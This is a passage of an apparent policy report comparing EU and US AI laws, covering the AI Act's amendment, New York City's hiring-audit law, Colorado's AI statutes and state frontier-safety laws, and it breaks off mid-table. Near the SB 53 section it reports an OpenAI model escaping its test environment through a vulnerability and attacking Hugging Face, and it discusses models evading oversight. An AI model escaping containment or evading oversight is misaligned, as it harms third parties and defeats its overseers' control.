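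The Act does not explain how to test, for example, whether a model can help make a pathogen. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to fill in such details, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter requires developers to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer decides in advance how much of each risk would be acceptable. It then tests the model, usually with help from outside evaluators, and adds safeguards if the risk is too high. It also sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

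This covers most of what MIRI and Karnofsky worried about in 2016. One weakness is that the company proposes its own limits, so a lot depends on whether the AI Office has the staff and the will to reject lax ones. Signing is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but must show its compliance some other way.

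### The amendment of 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the law. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 7 May 2026. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the duties for high-risk uses would otherwise have applied. According to White & Case, the EU had separated the AI changes from a wider package on digital law to meet that deadline.

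| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| Bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

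The sixteen-month delay for listed uses will have longer-lasting effects, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could start selling a CV-sorting program in November 2027 and keep selling it indefinitely without meeting the requirements, provided it left the design alone. Companies update software often, so many products will eventually lose the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

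Legislators started from a system's intended purpose in 2021, but in the new bans they also considered what a system could do, at least for a harm that had outraged the public. The bans cover systems whose makers intend them to produce the forbidden images, as well as systems whose training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the company has not put reasonable safeguards in place. A company that sells a general image generator can therefore break the law even if it did not intend the generator to produce such images.

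They also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose maker, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office is also solely responsible for supervising AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its inspectors can enter a company's premises, copy its records and seal its offices during an inspection.

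Other changes loosened the law. Machinery moved out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machines. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient. Companies still have to take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The Commission also lost its power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU by approving it through an implementing act.

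### Why the high-risk duties were late

According to the amendment's preamble, the delay happened because the technical standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for assessing systems were all late. Without standards, companies could not be sure what "appropriate" accuracy or data quality meant, and without enough approved notified bodies, some would have had nobody to check their systems. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026) also says the standards were not going to be ready in time.

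In 2023 the EU asked its standards bodies to finish the standards for the AI Act by April 2025. These bodies were used to questions like how much weight a lift cable should hold. The AI standards had to protect fundamental rights as well as safety, and engineers have much less experience measuring whether a system treats people fairly.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, also publicly asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled this out, but less than five months later the Commission proposed a pause for high-risk systems. The missing standards and the pressure from companies probably both mattered. The companies' complaint was hard to dismiss without the standards in place, and their pressure gave officials a reason to postpone the duties instead of issuing temporary guidance and enforcing the duties leniently.

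The firms had also asked for a pause in the duties for general-purpose models, but didn't get one. Those duties didn't depend on the missing standards, because developers could use the Code of Practice, which had arrived about two months late but before the duties began. So the chapter on poorly understood risks, which negotiators had finished in a hurry, took effect on time, while the part of the law on familiar harms, which the Commission had prepared since 2018, wasn't ready.

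This complicates the view that governments should wait until they understand a risk before they regulate it. Officials understood discrimination in hiring far better than loss of control over AI, but that understanding didn't help them build the system of standards and inspectors that product-safety law needs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because only a few companies make models with systemic risk, and a voluntary code that lets them set their own limits is easier to produce than standards for thousands of firms.

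### What stuck

Individual provisions of the Act proved easy to change, though most of it is still law. Within two years of the Act's entry into force, legislators moved dates by a year or more, took machinery out of the main regime and added bans. This fits the theory that rules are easier to change before companies have paid to comply with them. Some companies had been planning for August 2026, but none had yet had to follow the high-risk duties.

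There is little evidence of how the Act has affected companies' conduct, because the high-risk duties have never applied and the AI Office's enforcement powers are only four months old. Most leading developers signed the Code of Practice, but several had already published safety policies, so it is difficult to know how much the code changed their behavior.

The Act's framing of risk in tiers has lasted better. Negotiators argued about which uses belonged on the high-risk list, and in 2022 and 2023 both the Council and Parliament narrowed the category to exclude systems without a significant risk. None of the main texts between 2021 and 2024 replaced the tiers. The amendment made 43 changes to the Act but did not change the list in Annex III or the main duties for general-purpose models.

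The 2026 talks gave legislators little opportunity to rethink the Act's structure. In April, the presidency of the Council of the EU (2026) sent a note asking governments to be flexible on five subjects: the new bans, safety components, the AI Office's responsibilities, labels for AI-generated content, and the deadline for national test environments. A dispute over the list of regulated products then delayed the agreement past its expected date, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. With the old deadline approaching, trying to reconsider the tiers would have put its postponement at risk. An early framing can last simply because legislators always have more urgent work.

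The Act's structure may also have lasted because legislators still like it. Classifying AI by use is a sensible way to deal with unfair hiring, and the public record of the amendment contains no obvious example of a legislator who wanted a different structure but thought it was too late to change.

### An adaptable framing, or a bad fit

On the more favourable reading, the EU extended a law about products to cover catastrophic risk as well, without having to repeal anything. The chapter on general-purpose models has its own trigger, duties and supervisor, and a law on frontier models written from scratch in 2023 might have looked fairly similar.

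Waiting for ChatGPT before drafting the Act would also have delayed it. The Act took a little over three years to get from the Commission's draft to its entry into force. If the Commission had started the same process the day after ChatGPT's release, the law would have entered into force around March 2026. The duties for general-purpose models applied a year after entry into force, so on the same schedule they would have begun in 2027 instead of August 2025. The early draft was about other harms, but it gave Parliament a text to amend when the technology changed.

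On the less favourable reading, legislators had to fit catastrophic risk into a law meant for something else. Under the Act's definition of systemic risk, for example, a possible mass killing counts partly as an impact on the EU market. The Act's legal basis is the EU's power to regulate that market, and product-safety duties normally begin when a company offers a product for sale. A developer that used a dangerous model only for its own research could therefore argue that the Act didn't apply. The Code of Practice calls for companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, but that may not help with a model that is never put on the market.

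This gap matters a great deal to people who worry about loss of control, because a model could escape before its developer sold it to anyone. Defenders of the 2021 tiers didn't have to argue for the gap, because it followed from treating AI as a product. The Slovenian exemption had similarly followed from classifying each system by its purpose.

So far, more evidence supports the favourable reading. The exemption disappeared within months, three large governments failed to keep binding duties for models out of the law, and the 2026 bans partly dropped intended purpose as a criterion. Models that stay inside a company will be a harder test, because covering them means changing when the law's duties begin. The Commission's first full review of the Act is due by August 2029.

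## US state and local laws on hiring and discrimination

No company has yet had to follow the EU's high-risk rules on hiring software, so nobody knows how employers would respond to them. Two US laws on present harms are old enough to show what happens to a flawed early rule. New York City's Local Law 144 has applied to hiring software since July 2023. Colorado passed a much broader law on discrimination by AI in 2024, then repealed it before it took effect.

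Since 2020, Illinois has required employers who use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants, explain in general terms how the software works and get their consent. In 2022 the state added a reporting duty for employers who rely only on the software to decide whom to meet in person. This is a small example of layering, since the original duties stayed in place.

### New York City's bias audits

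New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. They must hire an independent auditor to check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool and the characteristics it assesses. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

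The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects people from one group divided by the highest rate for any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

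New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.4 without breaking the law, provided the employer publishes that ratio, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. The auditor of such a tool compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the employer interviews only the top 20 people, of whom 16 are men. The published ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1, but the same ratio for interviews is 4% ÷ 16%, or 0.25.

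Missing data can also distort the result. In 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose 20 more people had applied in their first example without stating their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would fall to 40/120 and the ratio to 0.67 if the tool rejected them all, or rise to 60/120 and 1 if it advanced them all. The researchers calculated such limits for real audits and found that, in the worst case, 70 per cent of the ratios would have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in sex and race, the figure would be 28 per cent.

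Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules don't specify how auditors should get access to the software, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Auditors can pool records from several employers, so a company may be able to publish an audit that contains none of its own data. They can also use test data when there are too few real records, and some audits used randomly generated scores, which don't measure how the tool treats real people.

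### Employers who decide whether the law applies

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human recruiter's. Suppose an employer gives a software score 40 per cent of the weight in its decisions and three other factors 20 per cent each. That employer needs an audit, but a competitor that gives the same software's score and four other factors 20 per cent each does not. Applicants can't see these weights, so they can't check whether an employer needs an audit.

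This definition took shape after the law passed. The city's consumer and worker protection agency proposed rules in September 2022, revised them in December and held another hearing in January 2023, according to CIO Dive. Gerchick and colleagues cite research which found that industry lobbying influenced the definition, which suggests that companies could limit the law by narrowing its rules, without having to defeat it.

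In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how many employers complied. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

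These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. An employer that published nothing may not use a hiring tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent its notice by email, or put its audit on a page that the students missed. It may also have paid for an audit and not published the result, which would be a violation. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of 26 employers who answered the researchers' follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

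The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent restaurants or warehouses. But Gerchick and colleagues got a similar result from a wider search for every audit published up to early November 2024. They found audits for about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. More than 98 per cent of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants, although much of that software may fall outside the law.

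An employer whose audit has bad results has a good reason to hide them. A year of fines for a single violation would total at most $547,500, while publishing a low impact ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer more. *Null Compliance* reports that auditors interviewed for a companion study had clients who paid for audits and then declined to publish them. The published results are therefore probably better than the average for all audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell sample were below 0.8.

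Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of their 116 audits. The two results can both hold because one report can contain many ratios. The 13 distinct reports in the Cornell study averaged about 30 ratios each, so a report could have one low ratio and still look good overall.

The law changed what some employers do. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reported that others had done the same, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. Whether applicants benefited is unknown, because no law requires human recruiters to publish their own impact ratios.

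### Weak enforcement of an unchanged law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, after auditing the first two years of New York City's Local Law 144, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with questions about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the responsible agency. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

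The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as the quality of the bias audits and the independence of the people who conducted them. The city declined to investigate all the possible violations fully. Researchers had found the 32 companies through their published bias audits, so the city was checking employers that had at least tried to comply, and its review did not cover those that had published no audit.

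The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. But applicants who can't tell whether the law covers an employer are unlikely to complain, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but it refused to study why it received so few complaints.

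Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the audit reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, which covers only eleven auditors. The theory of path dependence predicts that people who earn a living from a rule will defend it, and DCI's article advising employers to prepare for stricter enforcement fits that prediction. But the law wasn't strictly enforced in its first two years, so any lobbying by these auditors for strict enforcement during that time failed.

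Enforcement may be getting stronger even though the law's wording hasn't changed. Sam Levine, who led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, took over the city agency in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. The alert is mostly about prices and subscriptions, however, so a campaign against unaudited hiring software is still just a possibility.

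Local Law 144 is an example of drift, since the law has survived but its effect depends heavily on who runs the enforcing agency and how much money that agency has. For most of its existence, the law has constrained employers very little, and its best-informed critics want to make it stricter. People who feared premature regulation expected instead that a bad rule would keep constraining companies after everyone knew it was bad.

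### Colorado's law of 2024

Colorado's SB 24-205 applied to "high-risk" AI systems that helped make consequential decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job, a loan, a home, insurance or medical treatment. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. Those that used them also had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. They had to tell people about the system, explain unfavourable decisions and offer an appeal.

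Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations when he signed the bill on 17 May 2024. He worried about its effect on the state's technology companies and would have preferred a national law. He also objected that the law applied to the results of using AI regardless of the company's intent, and he asked legislators to reconsider this before the law's requirements were due to begin in February 2026.

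Polis signed the law even though he wanted it rewritten, betting that it would be easy to change. He had good reason to think so. Within a month, he, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had publicly promised to revise it. But a bill to amend the law failed in May 2025. By August, the officials most directly responsible for the law had wanted changes for over a year, and no company had yet had to comply with it. Legislators still couldn't agree on new duties at a special session that month, and only postponed the starting date to 30 June 2026.

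### The lawsuit and the replacement

In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal court to block Colorado's AI law. It made six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. xAI argued that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" that the First Amendment protects, and that the law would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views.

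On 24 April the US government moved to join the case, the first time it had done so against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In its press release, the Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent even unintentional differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes, but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

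Three days later, the court temporarily blocked enforcement, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) instead says Attorney General Phil Weiser promised not to enforce the law while its replacement was pending. Either way, companies no longer had much reason to fear the June deadline.

Legislators then moved quickly. They introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, both chambers had passed it by 9 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. The lawsuit probably helped, but legislators had been trying to rewrite the law for a year, and the deadline alone might have forced them to act.

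| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Required | Dropped |
| Yearly impact assessment | Required | Dropped |
| Notice that software will influence the decision | Required | Kept |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Required | Kept, within 30 days |
| Review by a human | Where technically feasible | Where commercially reasonable |
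| Start of duties | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 2027 |

The new law focuses on what happens after a decision. Suppose a bank's software helps it reject a loan application. The bank then has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the software played and tell the applicant how to find out more. The applicant can correct wrong information and ask for a human review. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and must not simply accept the software's answer. But the bank doesn't have to look for bias before it starts using the software.

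Discrimination is still illegal under older laws. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) states that complying with the new act is no defence against a discrimination claim. If an employer and its software supplier both contributed to discrimination, the court must divide the fault between them. The act also voids most contract clauses making one pay for the other's discrimination, and Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to check their contracts for such clauses at once. A supplier that could lose such a case has a reason to test its product, even though the state no longer requires testing.

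The old law was displaced, but it was unusually easy to remove because it had never applied, its sponsor led the effort to replace it, and the governor had never liked it.

A repealed law can still lead to a lasting precedent if it provokes a lawsuit. If a court accepted that building a model is protected expression, companies could use the ruling against other AI laws, including those on catastrophic risk. California could then find it harder to defend a safety law because of a Colorado discrimination law that never took effect. The Colorado case has not produced such a ruling so far. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) describes the case as still under way in October, with enforcement suspended. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) had warned that the case could also delay the new law. Safety researchers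 usually describe other routes to lock-in, but this one seems at least as plausible as a statute that can't be repealed.

### What other states copied

If states tend to copy the definitions in early laws, Colorado's should have spread. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in early 2025, with duties covering high-risk AI systems that helped make consequential decisions. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March, arguing that it would burden smaller companies and that existing laws already protected people from discrimination.

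A Texas legislator also began with a bill much like Colorado's, but the version that became law in June 2025 dropped most of the private sector's duties. It forbids developing or using AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the law, a difference in results, such as an impact ratio of 0.5, isn't enough by itself to prove that intent.

Illinois chose nearly the opposite rule in August 2024, when it amended its Human Rights Act to forbid employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, even unintentionally. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal. Legislators filed the bill in early 2023, before Colorado passed its law, so they can't have modeled it on Colorado's. They built on a civil-rights law that already had its own definitions and complaint system instead of creating a category of high-risk AI.

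None of these three states ended up with a law like Colorado's. Virginia and Texas both considered one and decided against it, and Colorado's own governor had given opponents plenty of arguments. The four states behaved more like states that learn from each other's mistakes than like the copying states in the urn model, though four is far too few for a real test.

### Whether "consequential decisions" outlived the law

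Colorado's 2026 law drops the "high-risk" AI category used in the 2024 law it replaced, but its duties still centre on consequential decisions. Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that it still applies broadly to AI used in such decisions, though the duties are lighter. It regulates much the same things as before, except that legislators removed legal services from the list of decisions. The harm it addresses changed more, since the 2024 law was mainly meant to prevent discrimination, while the 2026 law is mainly meant to let people understand and challenge decisions about them.

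Legislators kept the phrase "consequential decision" even though they rewrote many of the definitions around it and replaced "artificial intelligence system" with "automated decision-making technology", a term already used in California's privacy rules. This suggests they found the phrase useful. But they also had about two weeks to pass the bill, and Rodriguez had sponsored both laws, so they were not really starting from scratch.

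The idea is also older than Colorado's AI laws. In 2021, Virginia and Colorado passed general privacy laws that let people opt out of some automated profiling used in decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", including decisions on loans, housing, jobs and health care. The EU had used almost the same phrase in its 2016 data protection law, and American civil-rights laws had covered employment, housing and credit for decades before that. Legislators who waited until 2026 to regulate AI would still have had the same list to draw on.

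This weakens the case that premature AI regulation locks in framings. If an old framing guided legislators, it came mostly from civil-rights and privacy law, and safety researchers could not have prevented it by asking everyone to wait. That framing may still have limited what legislators considered an AI problem, since the state's main AI law does not deal with what the most capable models can do.

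Laws that share vocabulary can still differ greatly. California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions both begin on 1 January 2027, but in *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes their thresholds as vastly different. California covers technology that replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. Colorado covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. An employer that weighted a software score equally with four other factors would fall outside New York City's rule and probably outside California's, but could well have duties in Colorado.

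New York City's early law on hiring software did not stop its politicians from hearing about other dangers of AI, though a hearing is much easier to get than a law. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes a City Council hearing in October 2026, five years after the council approved an audit for hiring software. Unions and worker advocates spoke alongside Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, who warned about extinction and said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path.

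### The fear that protections would erode

Consumer and civil-rights groups have mostly worried about the opposite of lock-in, because they see laws that start out weak or that companies weaken before anyone enforces them. Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, want audits to cover more kinds of discrimination and to be kept in a central public collection, so that employers can't quietly replace or remove them. They also discuss the danger of "audit washing", in which a superficial audit makes a biased tool look respectable. A weak law can do this kind of harm even if it costs companies almost nothing.

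The record fits their fear better than the fear of rule lock-in. New York's agency wrote a narrow definition and then hardly enforced it. Colorado postponed the duties in its law, then dropped the strongest ones and replaced them with rights that people can use only after a decision has gone against them. Colorado never tried the dropped duties, so we don't know whether they would have reduced discrimination. Some companies might have completed a yearly assessment and changed nothing else.

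The argument over Colorado's new law has extended to the rules that the attorney general must write for it. In October 2026 the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged the state to strengthen its draft rules. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted narrower rules, including on when to presume that software materially influenced a decision. The attorney general's office had already said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but Crenshaw complained on the Chamber's behalf that this statement would not bind the office later.

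Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation before suing. Applicants can't sue under the new act themselves. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 to carry out the act in its first budget year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee.

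## State laws on catastrophic risk and the push for federal preemption

By mid-2026 three states had binding laws on catastrophic AI risk: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Each had already passed a law on present harms from AI.

The earlier laws may still have caused some delay, but the best-documented setbacks had other causes. In California, the governor vetoed the first bill. In Utah, a Republican legislator's frontier bill failed in the state senate in 2026 after a letter from the Trump administration (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

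### SB 1047 and its veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and some costly modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check their customers' identities.

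Experts told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have thought this too burdensome at the time (*Toward a Federal Framework*).

Elon Musk and the deep learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. After some amendments, Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Meta argued that the required risk assessments were too broad and could hinder innovation, according to Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). Critics in universities and start-ups feared that companies would stop publishing models openly if they could be liable for what others did with modified copies.

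The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His veto message is an argument against premature regulation. He wrote that the bill, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on more evidence about what AI systems could do.

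He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for important decisions. The EU's risk tiers and Colorado's focus on "consequential decisions" share this framing. His use of it to reject a bill on catastrophic risk is probably the best American evidence that a framing built for present harms can hinder efforts to address catastrophic risk.

But Newsom didn't keep to this framing for long. A year later he signed SB 53, which applies regardless of how a model is used. It also kept the 10^26 threshold, including the flaw he had complained about. Perhaps he minded a poor threshold less when the duties attached to it were lighter, which would be reasonable, or perhaps the duties had been his main objection all along.

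### What the narrower law requires

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which appeared in June 2025. It recommended transparency, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. Someone who favours waiting could call this a success, since the state took a year to learn more and then acted. But California also went a year without a law and lost SB 1047's strongest duties.

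SB 53 mostly lets companies write their own safety rules and then holds them to those rules. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk, protects its unreleased models from theft and responds to critical incidents. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", a term the law doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2025), it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from their use of models, normally every three months (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). The law also bars retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger.

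SB 53 was the first of the American bills to list a model's escape from human control as a route to catastrophe. The framework must also cover risks from models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The EU's AI Act may not cover such models.

New York's RAISE Act began closer to SB 1047 and ended closer to SB 53. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of changes, which lawmakers made afterwards in what New York calls a chapter amendment. CSIS traces how the provisions moved:

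| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE, early text | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Means of full shutdown | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Required | Disclose whether used | Required | Disclose whether used |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger |
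| Loss of control listed as a risk | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The early text of RAISE also covered distilled models that cost as little as $5 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown how capable such a model could be. CSIS thinks legislators dropped this provision because companies might soon find another way to make small models powerful, which a rule that named distillation would miss. If so, the legislators responded to a worry about premature regulation by narrowing the bill's coverage. The amended law uses California's revenue test instead.

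Illinois's SB 315 does require outside audits. Bullock, the lawyer who had criticised the audits in Anthropic's draft bill, doubts these will work either, partly because the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules on what an audit must include (Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*).

The safety plan and incident reporting survived from the failed bill, but most of the duties that would have let someone other than the developer stop or check a model did not. California's definition of catastrophic risk has spread quickly. New York raised or lowered its figures to match, and Illinois, the pending Massachusetts bill and federal drafts use the same threshold of 50 casualties. CSIS attributes the resemblance to the same companies, experts and campaign groups working on all of these texts.

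This sort of copying could lock in a framing, and in this case safety advocates helped write the original. The definition requires the damage to come from a single incident. If criminals used a model in six separate attacks that killed ten people each, the 60 deaths would not meet it. Nobody knows yet whether that matters, but a legislature that wanted to cover such attacks would now have to depart from the standard definition.

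### How companies have complied

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's duties are due to begin a year later, so nearly all the evidence about these laws comes from California. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks "have weak teeth". Some lacked numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decisions. Because European duties were arriving at about the same time, it's hard to say how much of this was due to California's law.

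The frameworks vary in quality, and the state can do little about that. Bullock describes xAI's framework as cursory and general but says it complies with the law.

A company can now pay up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025)). That gives companies a reason to promise less. TensorFeed, a news site, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each now keep a voluntary safety policy and a separate framework for legal compliance. The separation may be harmless organization, but it could also mean that the law can't enforce the more ambitious promises.

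In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. The dispute was partly about whether the framework's wording was clear. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but no penalty seems to have followed.

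In July, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to a letter from state attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026), the company had failed to confirm that the environment was isolated, and the model got out through a software vulnerability. The incident was close to what SB 53 was written to address, but it fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. The rules probably did not apply because the act generally counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

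The mistake was a definition that was too narrow. The company that had been lobbying against such laws now wants California to strengthen this one. If the legislature does so in 2027, it will have corrected the error within about two years of passing the law. Whether California is allowed to make that change could depend on Congress.

### Attempts to override the states

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of most state AI laws, with essentially nothing to replace them, as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders were trying again by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

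Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. Because a president can't repeal state laws by order, it set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considers onerous. The order did not deter New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado. Utah's failed bill suggests that a letter can be enough to stop legislation where the president's party controls the legislature, although the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator.

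In 2026 the argument moved from whether Congress should override state laws to what it should offer in return. Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June. It would have required safety frameworks, incident reports and licensed outside auditors, and given the federal AI testing centre $100 million a year. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model.

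People disagreed about how much that phrase covered. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would leave the state frontier laws alone. Bullock thought it would override them and a good deal more, probably including Colorado's new law on automated decisions and a California law on disclosing training data. He argues that courts look at what a law does as well as what it names. In 2012, the Supreme Court held that California's ban on selling meat from pigs treated in certain ways was really a rule for slaughterhouses, which federal law reserved to the federal government. A state rule that a chatbot company could obey only by retraining its model might be overridden for the same reason.

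The sponsors narrowed the override within about seven weeks. Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers covering transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the intended targets. State laws on the use of AI, on children and on government purchasing would survive.

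| Measure | Effect on state laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
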